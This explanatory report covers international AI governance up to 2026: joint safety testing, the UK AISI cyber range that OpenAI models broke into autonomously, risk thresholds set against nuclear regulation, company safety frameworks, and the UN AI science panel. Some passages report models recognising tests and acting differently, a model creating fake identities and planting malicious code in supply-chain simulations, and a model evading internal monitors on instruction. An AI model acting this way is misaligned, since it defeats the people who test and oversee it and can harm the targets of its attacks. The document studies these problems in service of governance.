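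The network has run several joint exercises. In the first, for a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, sticking to the facts in a supplied document, and performance in several languages. A third exercise in 2025 moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The members mainly wanted to learn whether different teams could run the same test and get comparable results, and they were not deciding whether a model was fit for release.

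The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice at about the same time, a little over two years after ministers meeting there had promised testing guidelines. Guidance on best practice still falls short of a standard, and the participants at Bletchley had listed the two as separate tasks.

### A test of 2026

The British institute's best-known test so far measured whether models could break into a company's computers without human help. It used a cyber range, a simulated network that testers can attack safely. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company, so the institute built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and "no deliberately planted route to compromise", according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra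 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so a model has to find a way in that the designers did not plant.

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The institute then tested three OpenAI models on it.

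| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

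The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not reflect what the public can do with the released versions. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI Security Institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, also states this limit. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters most for judging real attacks. The institute has acknowledged that its ranges generally lack active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts, both of which an intruder would face in a well-run company.

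Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this particular network. If the model's true success rate on it were only 78%, it would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher. But all twelve runs attacked the same network. Drug trials treat hundreds of different patients because people vary, and company networks vary too. The Zero Energy test was more like treating one patient twelve times. It shows that the model can break into a hardened network, but not how many real ones it could break into.

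### What followed, and what nobody had to do

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model was on sale. OpenAI launched it within about a week, and the institute published its results on 1 December. At launch, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability. Its own threshold for that rating is a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The institute said its results supported the rating.

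The National Cyber Security Centre gave the clearest public response in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), where Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency urged organisations to reassess their resilience now, so the immediate work fell to hospitals, banks and other possible targets.

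The test result did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department, so it could not have held up the launch as the FDA held up Lykos. No text from Bletchley or Seoul required OpenAI to hand over the model, wait for the results or act on them. The institute's test had a clear endpoint, which was whether the model got through the network, but no public authority had decided in advance how success should affect release.

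The division of labour agreed at Bletchley made the United States mainly responsible for evaluating OpenAI's models, although countries where a model is deployed remained responsible for protecting their own citizens. The United States' own testing arrangements are also voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for testing advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The EU's stricter AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find faults, but developers do not need a regulator's approval before release.

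### Whether the tests are good enough

Many people doubt that AI tests could support a certificate, even if somebody had the power to issue one. Engineers who certify aircraft know much about how wings fail, partly because investigators have studied crashes for a century. A wing must generally withstand 1.5 times the greatest load engineers expect in service. Nobody can calculate a comparable limit for a general-purpose model, because people will use it in ways its developer never thought of.

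The tests also go out of date quickly. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the models beat it the first time the institute used it. A range that every new model beats cannot show which models are more dangerous. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found similar doubts about the state of the science and questions about evaluators' independence.

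A harder problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. A similar problem arose in car emissions testing, where Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected a test and cut pollution until it was over. The EU now also measures emissions on the road, where test conditions are harder for software to identify. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but a model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, so investigators may find no line of code responsible.

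How much this matters depends on what the test measures. In a test of ability, a model that suspects it is being tested can hide a skill but cannot fake one, so the Zero Energy successes are evidence of skill whether or not the models knew they were in a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, because a model can also fail for lack of effort or good instructions. Tests of conduct are more easily distorted. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports on another British government test, in which the model created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated software projects. If the model sometimes recognised the simulation, it might have behaved better than it would outside, or worse because it took the exercise for a game, and the 29.2% figure does not show which.

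Supporters of testing can reply that regulators in older fields had power before good tests existed. American drug companies have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug since 1938, but the law did not require proof of effectiveness from well-controlled trials until 1962. Because regulators could refuse a drug, companies had a reason to produce better evidence. This is a good argument against postponing all rules until the science is mature. It helps less in choosing a standard for AI, because human biology barely changed between 1938 and 1962, while the British institute's April 2026 benchmark was too easy by the autumn.

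Others have focused on who does the testing. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on all frontier AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose their methods and take no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to host evaluators from several organisations, which would be free to publish their disagreements. In one respect these conditions are stricter than the rules for medicines, where the company hoping to sell a drug usually pays for the trial.

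Such conditions would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result, but they would not make a poor test informative. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title. An evaluator with full access to the company and its systems could still be running a test that will not be adequate for the next model.

California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits of AI, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), though lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. If audits were mandatory, a company could no longer decline to be examined. The audits would amount to certification only if the law also set a standard and authorised somebody to decide whether a model had met it.

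## Risk thresholds

A test result can settle whether a product is safe enough only if someone has decided in advance which results are unacceptable. A risk threshold does this by setting a level of risk or capability at which people must respond in a specified way. A complete threshold includes a quantity to measure, a limit on that quantity, a response, and someone with the authority to decide that a case has reached the limit. For a speed limit, these are the car's speed, the posted maximum, a fine and a court.

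### The British nuclear limits

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, measures risk mainly as the chance of death in a given year. It published its limits in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). A person living near a site should face no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying from a radiation accident there. Below 1 in a million a year, ONR considers the risk "broadly acceptable" and generally does not press for more improvements. The chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, should also not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year.

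If a site exceeds an upper limit, ONR considers shutting it down or restricting what it does. The site may keep operating only if the operator shows that nothing practicable would reduce the risk in the short term, and has a plan to reduce it later. ONR allows this because closing a site does not always reduce the risk. A store of old radioactive waste, for example, stays dangerous even when nobody is running it.

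The operator calculates the risk and writes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the site is safe. ONR then assesses the case and can refuse permission.

Apart from some legal limits on radiation doses, the limits are ONR policy, not law. The law requires operators to keep reducing risk, even at sites well below the limits, until the money, time or trouble needed for the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Inspectors use the numbers mostly to decide where to concentrate and when to consider closure. ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the same limits for accidents and repeats that the framework "has no legal status".

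### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the international AI text closest to this model. In May 2024, the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced that sixteen companies had each promised to publish, by the Paris summit less than nine months later, a safety framework covering a sequence of steps.

The company assesses a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. It then monitors how close each model is to a threshold.

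The company also describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the threshold, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft. It continues to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would be low enough. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

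This is the firmest stopping rule in any of the texts. It is fairly clear about what companies must do when a threshold is reached, but it leaves open what the threshold measures. Companies may define thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. Each company chooses its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it. Companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking these decisions.

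Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The word "intolerable" may remind British readers of nuclear regulation. The British government co-hosted the Seoul summit, and ONR's limits go back to *The Tolerability of Risks from Nuclear Power Stations*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive published in 1992. But "tolerable risk" is a common phrase in risk management, and no drafter is on record as taking it from the nuclear industry.

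Anthropic did document a borrowing from a different field when it published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. It said its "AI Safety Levels" loosely followed the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under that system, more dangerous germs require stronger containment, and nobody has to calculate the yearly chance that a germ will kill someone.

### The governments' promise and its follow-up

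The next day, in paragraph 1.2 of their statement, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit acknowledged their own role in identifying thresholds at which the risks from frontier models "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". In paragraph W3, they planned to identify these thresholds with companies, universities and campaign groups, and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

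The ministers were concerned about models that could help with chemical and biological weapons, and about models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, explained how the two promises fitted together. Companies would set the thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would collaborate on "thresholds where risks become severe". Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does both jobs, setting its limits and deciding what happens when a site exceeds them.

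The ministers had agreed only to try to have proposals ready. The hosts somewhat overstated this promise in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

Some work on thresholds followed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had already published principles on AI, and in the autumn of 2024 it ran a public consultation. Its *Seeking your views* asked how governments and companies could set thresholds and what requirements should apply to a system that exceeds one. In November, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held a conference in San Francisco for about 100 invited guests. The UK government asked the guests for ideas on company safety plans and on how to set thresholds.

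The OECD and its academic partners also surveyed experts (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part and 116 completed the survey. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose publicly when a model exceeds one. They disagreed about how many thresholds to have and how to justify any particular one. The survey had no direct question on whether thresholds are a good idea, so it is not evidence that experts want them.

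Four days before France presented the Paris statement, the OECD and the British institute held a session on thresholds as a side event of the summit. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cites the ministers' ambition from Seoul and promises insights from other industries. The speakers included Véronique Rouyer, who headed nuclear safety technology and regulation at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, and Peng Wei, an aerospace engineer. The session is a documented case of organisers looking to nuclear power and aviation for precedents. Because it took place after the Seoul texts were written, it cannot show where their wording came from.

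By the time of the Paris summit, the ministers' promise had led to a consultation, a conference, a survey and a panel discussion, but governments had announced no shared thresholds. The full survey report came out in August 2025, six months after the summit. *AI risk thresholds*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, had urged governments to adopt interim limits in Paris, "even if imperfect", and revise them as the science improved. The Paris statement mentions the earlier voluntary commitments but not thresholds or the plan to propose them.

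### Risk, capability and computing power

People use "threshold" for limits on different quantities, which is part of the difficulty. Schuett and colleagues distinguish several kinds, three of which matter most here.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the Paris session.

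A capability threshold sets how much a model can do before extra safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold, for instance, covers a model that can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish. Such a threshold is closer to a measure of what ONR calls a hazard (anything that could cause harm) than of risk (the chance that the harm will happen). The same model poses a greater risk if anybody can download it than if only a few vetted customers can use it.

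A computing-power threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or ten million billion billion. The developer must then notify the European Commission. It must also take on extra duties, including evaluating the model, unless it persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong.

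The computing-power threshold is the most complete of the AI thresholds. It has a countable quantity, a published limit, a legal response and a public authority to apply it. But it measures the computing used to train a model, not the danger the model poses, and developers can often build a more capable model with the same amount of computing. Experts in the OECD survey widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. The threshold works better for choosing which models to examine.

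### What the companies published

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty published the framework they had promised, according to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Ten of those twelve were from the original sixteen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

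The promise probably prompted some companies to act. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, the year of the Seoul deadline.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds and nine have conditions for halting deployment. Only eight have conditions for halting development, although every signatory had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not control.

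The most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), was much harsher. It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, or wrote that they "may consider" a pause. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

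These scores partly measure how far AI companies are behind industries with decades of practice, and they cover what companies wrote rather than what they did. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the immaturity of the science cannot be the only reason for the low scores.

Frameworks also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. The Seoul commitments allow revisions if the company publicly explains them, and it makes sense to drop a threshold that has proved useless. But a company may also relax a limit as its models approach it. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic said in its May 2025 version that sophisticated cyber-attacks might need a threshold but left the matter undecided, then dropped the category in its February 2026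 version. In mid-2026, Google DeepMind had one cyber threshold and OpenAI had two, so a model with the same abilities could trigger safeguards at one company and none at another.

### Thresholds in law

Since 2025, lawmakers have made some of these promises binding, mostly by requiring companies to set their own thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define risk tiers, mainly by capability, and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. Mistral, which had not published a framework when METR made its count, took on these duties by signing. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act.

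California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act uses a similar definition. Both laws specify how severe a catastrophe must be but not how likely. ONR's limit for disasters specifies both, with 100 deaths and a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year.

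Under the Californian law, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. This could reward vagueness, because a company with a precise threshold is easier to catch than one that promised to act "as appropriate".

| Text or rule | Quantity | Limit | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
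| British nuclear regulation | Yearly chance of death | 1 in 10,000 for a person near the site | Regulator considers closure or restrictions | ONR |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Company's choice | Company's choice | Safeguards, or no development or release | The company |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Severity of risk without safeguards | Proposals to follow | None | Not stated |
| Paris statement | None | None | None | Nobody |
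| EU code of practice | Mainly capabilities | Company's choice | No release if the risk is unacceptable | The company, under the Commission's supervision |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries and damage | More than 50 people or $1 billion, with no probability | Company must follow its own framework | The company, with fines for violations |

### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI became the first company to report that one of its models might have reached the highest cyber threshold in its framework. A model can reach it by exploiting unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

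On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra. While still uncertain, it tightened access to the model, isolated its test environments, and suspended internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. Nuclear operators similarly use cautious assumptions when they are unsure of a risk.

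On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence, which included a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it.

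OpenAI had therefore made a real measurement, but deciding whether Astra had reached the limit still took judgment, because the framework gives no number for "many" systems.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added automatic monitors that could stop suspicious activity. It also restricted the most advanced cyber functions, at first to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

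The Seoul commitments allow a developer to release a model that has crossed the highest threshold, because they forbid release only when safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Nuclear regulators also judge the risk that remains after safeguards, since an uncontained reactor core would kill people.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. When the company tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyber-attacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier model. The monitors and other layers would have to catch the rest. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. Outsiders could check the model's abilities against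 the threshold, but they could not check the decision to release it in the same way, because OpenAI had not published a figure for how much remaining risk would be too much. OpenAI made that decision itself and stood to earn money from the release.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Experts at the Paris session disagreed about whether AI companies could copy the risk thresholds used in nuclear power. Some pointed out that frontier models are new, change constantly and have many uses, so there are few past incidents from which to estimate risk. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks typically have no explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike nuclear power and aviation.

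The reply is fair, but nuclear engineers had an advantage. Major accidents are rare, so ONR also has little direct experience of them. But engineers can work out how an accident might develop from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, whereas an AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates. The tolerability limits themselves also draw on what ONR calls "actual industrial information".

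Anterola and colleagues tried to do a comparable calculation for cyber-attacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and by the harm from each success. They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, so the yearly harm is $100 million. If AI raised this to 1,500 attempts with a 3% success rate, the harm would be $225 million, so AI would have added $125 million.

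An attacker must usually get through several stages, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each stage. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has an 80% chance at each, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). At 90% per stage, it succeeds about 59% of the time. A modest error in measuring a model's skill could therefore cause a large error in the estimated risk.

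The available data are also poor. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion. The researchers chose many of the other figures as illustrations, and they do not offer the result as a rule for deciding on releases. Their method is still useful because it forces a company to state its assumptions, which others can then dispute.

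Nuclear regulators do not set numerical limits for every risk, either. ONR does not apply its yearly limits to sabotage or theft, because an "intelligent adversary", unlike a failing valve, plans around the defences. For security, it relies on qualitative judgments about threats, weak points and possible consequences. Most AI thresholds concern deliberate misuse, so nuclear security is a better comparison for them than nuclear safety. The lack of numbers in company frameworks is therefore a less serious flaw than the critics suggest, at least for cyber-attacks and weapons.

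But ONR still makes the final judgment on both security and safety. Participants in the OECD survey saw conflicts of interest as a problem for AI thresholds, since a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below a limit. More precise numbers would not solve this, because somebody would still have to choose the assumptions behind them.

The best argument for capability thresholds is that people can test them now. A company can measure whether a model completes an attack, and a government institute can repeat the test, whereas nobody can directly observe a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Capability thresholds also let developers act before anyone has been hurt, when there are no accident statistics. On this view, which Leonie Koessler and colleagues developed in 2024, a rough estimate of risk should guide where to set the capability threshold, and reaching that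 threshold in a test should then trigger the safeguards.

Several participants in Paris warned that it is hard to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability, and the right capability limit may change when a company releases a model more widely or attackers learn to use it better. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a numerical limit on expected harm. A developer that waited for one would have no biological threshold, so for now it has to watch for signs that a model gives people meaningful help in developing such weapons, and strengthen the model's safeguards when it finds them.

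## Shared scientific assessment

Governments struggle to agree on limits to risk when they disagree about the evidence. Climate negotiators faced this problem in the 1980s and turned to scientific assessment, in which experts regularly review existing evidence for governments but do not regulate. This borrowing is easy to establish because Britain's prime minister publicly named its source.

### How the IPCC works

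Two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and nearly every government has since joined. It does no research of its own. Governments agree on an outline for each report, then they and scientific organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments picks several hundred, who work unpaid. The authors review thousands of published papers and state how sure they are in fixed terms, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts. For the 2021 volume on the physics of climate change, the authors had to address about 78,000 comments.

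Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The delegates must all accept each sentence, and the authors can refuse any change that contradicts the evidence in the full report. The delegates accept the full report as a whole, without editing it. Governments can make the summary vaguer or shorter. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although these stayed in the full report. But a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later in a climate negotiation.

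The IPCC does not recommend policies. It can calculate how far emissions would have to fall to limit warming to 1.5°C, but it does not tell a government to adopt a carbon tax.

### "An IPCC for AI"

In 2018, Canada and France announced an AI panel modelled on the IPCC, but it became the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that ran projects and did not write regular assessments. Ursula von der Leyen revived the idea in September 2023. Science|Business reported that she wanted "a similar body for AI" that would include scientists, technology companies and independent experts.

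The next proposal came from two industry figures: Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and then ran Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), published two weeks before the Bletchley summit, called for "an IPCC for AI" that would report regularly on which models existed, what they could do and where they might be in three years. Suleyman and Schmidt particularly liked the IPCC's practice of leaving research and policy proposals to others, which they thought would keep an AI panel cheap and free of conflicts of interest.

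Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller version. The panel would deal only with safety and security and would avoid acquiring regulatory authority. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel able to share detailed information. Two of the seven co-authors, Suleyman and Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, ran companies that the panel would have assessed.

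Some writers opposed the idea from the start. spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) argued that experts were making some of the most misleading claims about AI, so a panel of them would not be impartial. CEI's *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea* preferred market forces to "state planners", but a panel without powers cannot plan anything. The objection to experts is harder to dismiss, because the choice of members can bias an assessment even if every claim in it is sourced.

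Rishi Sunak took up the proposal on 26 October 2023, when he said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023) that "we should take inspiration from" the IPCC and promised to propose a global expert panel. He made the borrowing explicit a week later at Bletchley, saying in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) that the idea of a "State of the Science" report was "inspired by the way" the IPCC was set up to reach a scientific consensus.

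Sunak had proposed that a panel nominated by countries and organisations would publish the report. At Bletchley, countries promised to nominate experts, but Yoshua Bengio would chair the production of the report, and the nominated experts would advise his team of writers.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In the declaration, governments said they wanted to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks from frontier AI. The UK government described the promised report as "international, independent and inclusive". Its authors, like the IPCC's, would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

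Bengio's team published an interim version of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* days before the Seoul summit in May 2024. On its page for the report, the UK government described the work in almost the same words as the declaration. Governments in Seoul noted the interim report, and in the Statement of Intent ten countries and the EU aimed to use such assessments to guide policy. This went further than Bletchley, where governments had mostly treated understanding as a goal in itself.

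The full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. In a press release from the UK government, Bengio called it "a common basis for policymakers around the world". But the signatories in Paris reaffirmed a commitment to a different body, a UN scientific panel. UN members had decided to create the panel the previous September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy.

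The Paris statement therefore retained scientific assessment but not testing or thresholds. Britain, which had started the earlier assessment, did not support the statement but later spoke in favour of the UN panel.

### Three ways to write an assessment

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate science, impacts and possible responses | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
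| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |
| Who chooses the authors | A bureau that governments elect, mostly from government nominations | The chair, whom the UK chose; countries nominate advisers | The UN Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None, though advisers comment on drafts | None |
| Frequency | Every six or seven years, with special reports in between | About once a year, with two shorter updates in late 2025 | Once a year, with briefs as needed |
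| Budget | Several million Swiss francs a year, mainly from governments | The UK government provides the secretariat | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations |

Both AI bodies adopted the IPCC's practice of reviewing existing research and its rule against recommending policy. They did not adopt its line-by-line approval process, through which governments reach consensus on the scientists' findings.

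The UN deliberately chose how closely to tie its AI panel to governments, after countries argued about it. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, for administrative guidance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but Oweke counted four panel members whose main jobs were at big American technology firms.

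Oweke noted that governments have found it harder to agree on IPCC reports as climate change has become more politicised. An AI panel that needed the United States and China to approve every sentence might never have published anything. But without an approval requirement, governments never promised to accept the panel's findings.

The two AI assessments also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites his *International AI Safety Report 2026* for some of its main points, including how far safety testing depends on what developers choose to share. Agreement between the two reports therefore does not amount to two independent findings.

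### The vote on the panel

The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Its members decide how many briefs to write between annual reports.

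Governments adopted the resolution on the AI panel without a vote. On the same day, the United States insisted on a recorded vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could have done the same with the AI panel resolution but chose not to.

By February 2026 the United States had changed its approach. It demanded a vote on the 40 people whom António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed for the artificial intelligence panel from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

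The American delegation called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to regulate or stifle AI. Its delegate said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. She also complained that the UN had not been open about how it chose the panel's members.

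The argument about authority is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which gives the panel no power over anybody. The complaint about the selection is stronger, since governments could only accept or reject the whole list. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United States voted against the list, which included two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer.

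Other governments mostly said what they wanted from the panel. The EU stressed the panel's independence. Britain asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and settling disagreements, which the resolution had left open. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and institutions) as a core issue.

### What the panel found

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, held its first in-person meeting in Madrid in April, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Policymakers face what it calls an "evidence dilemma", in which they can either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps find that it is too late to act.

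The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. It also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Some 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

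These passages on inequality and language respond to requests from China and the developing countries. They also make the report broader than Bengio's earlier one, which concentrated on risks from general-purpose AI.

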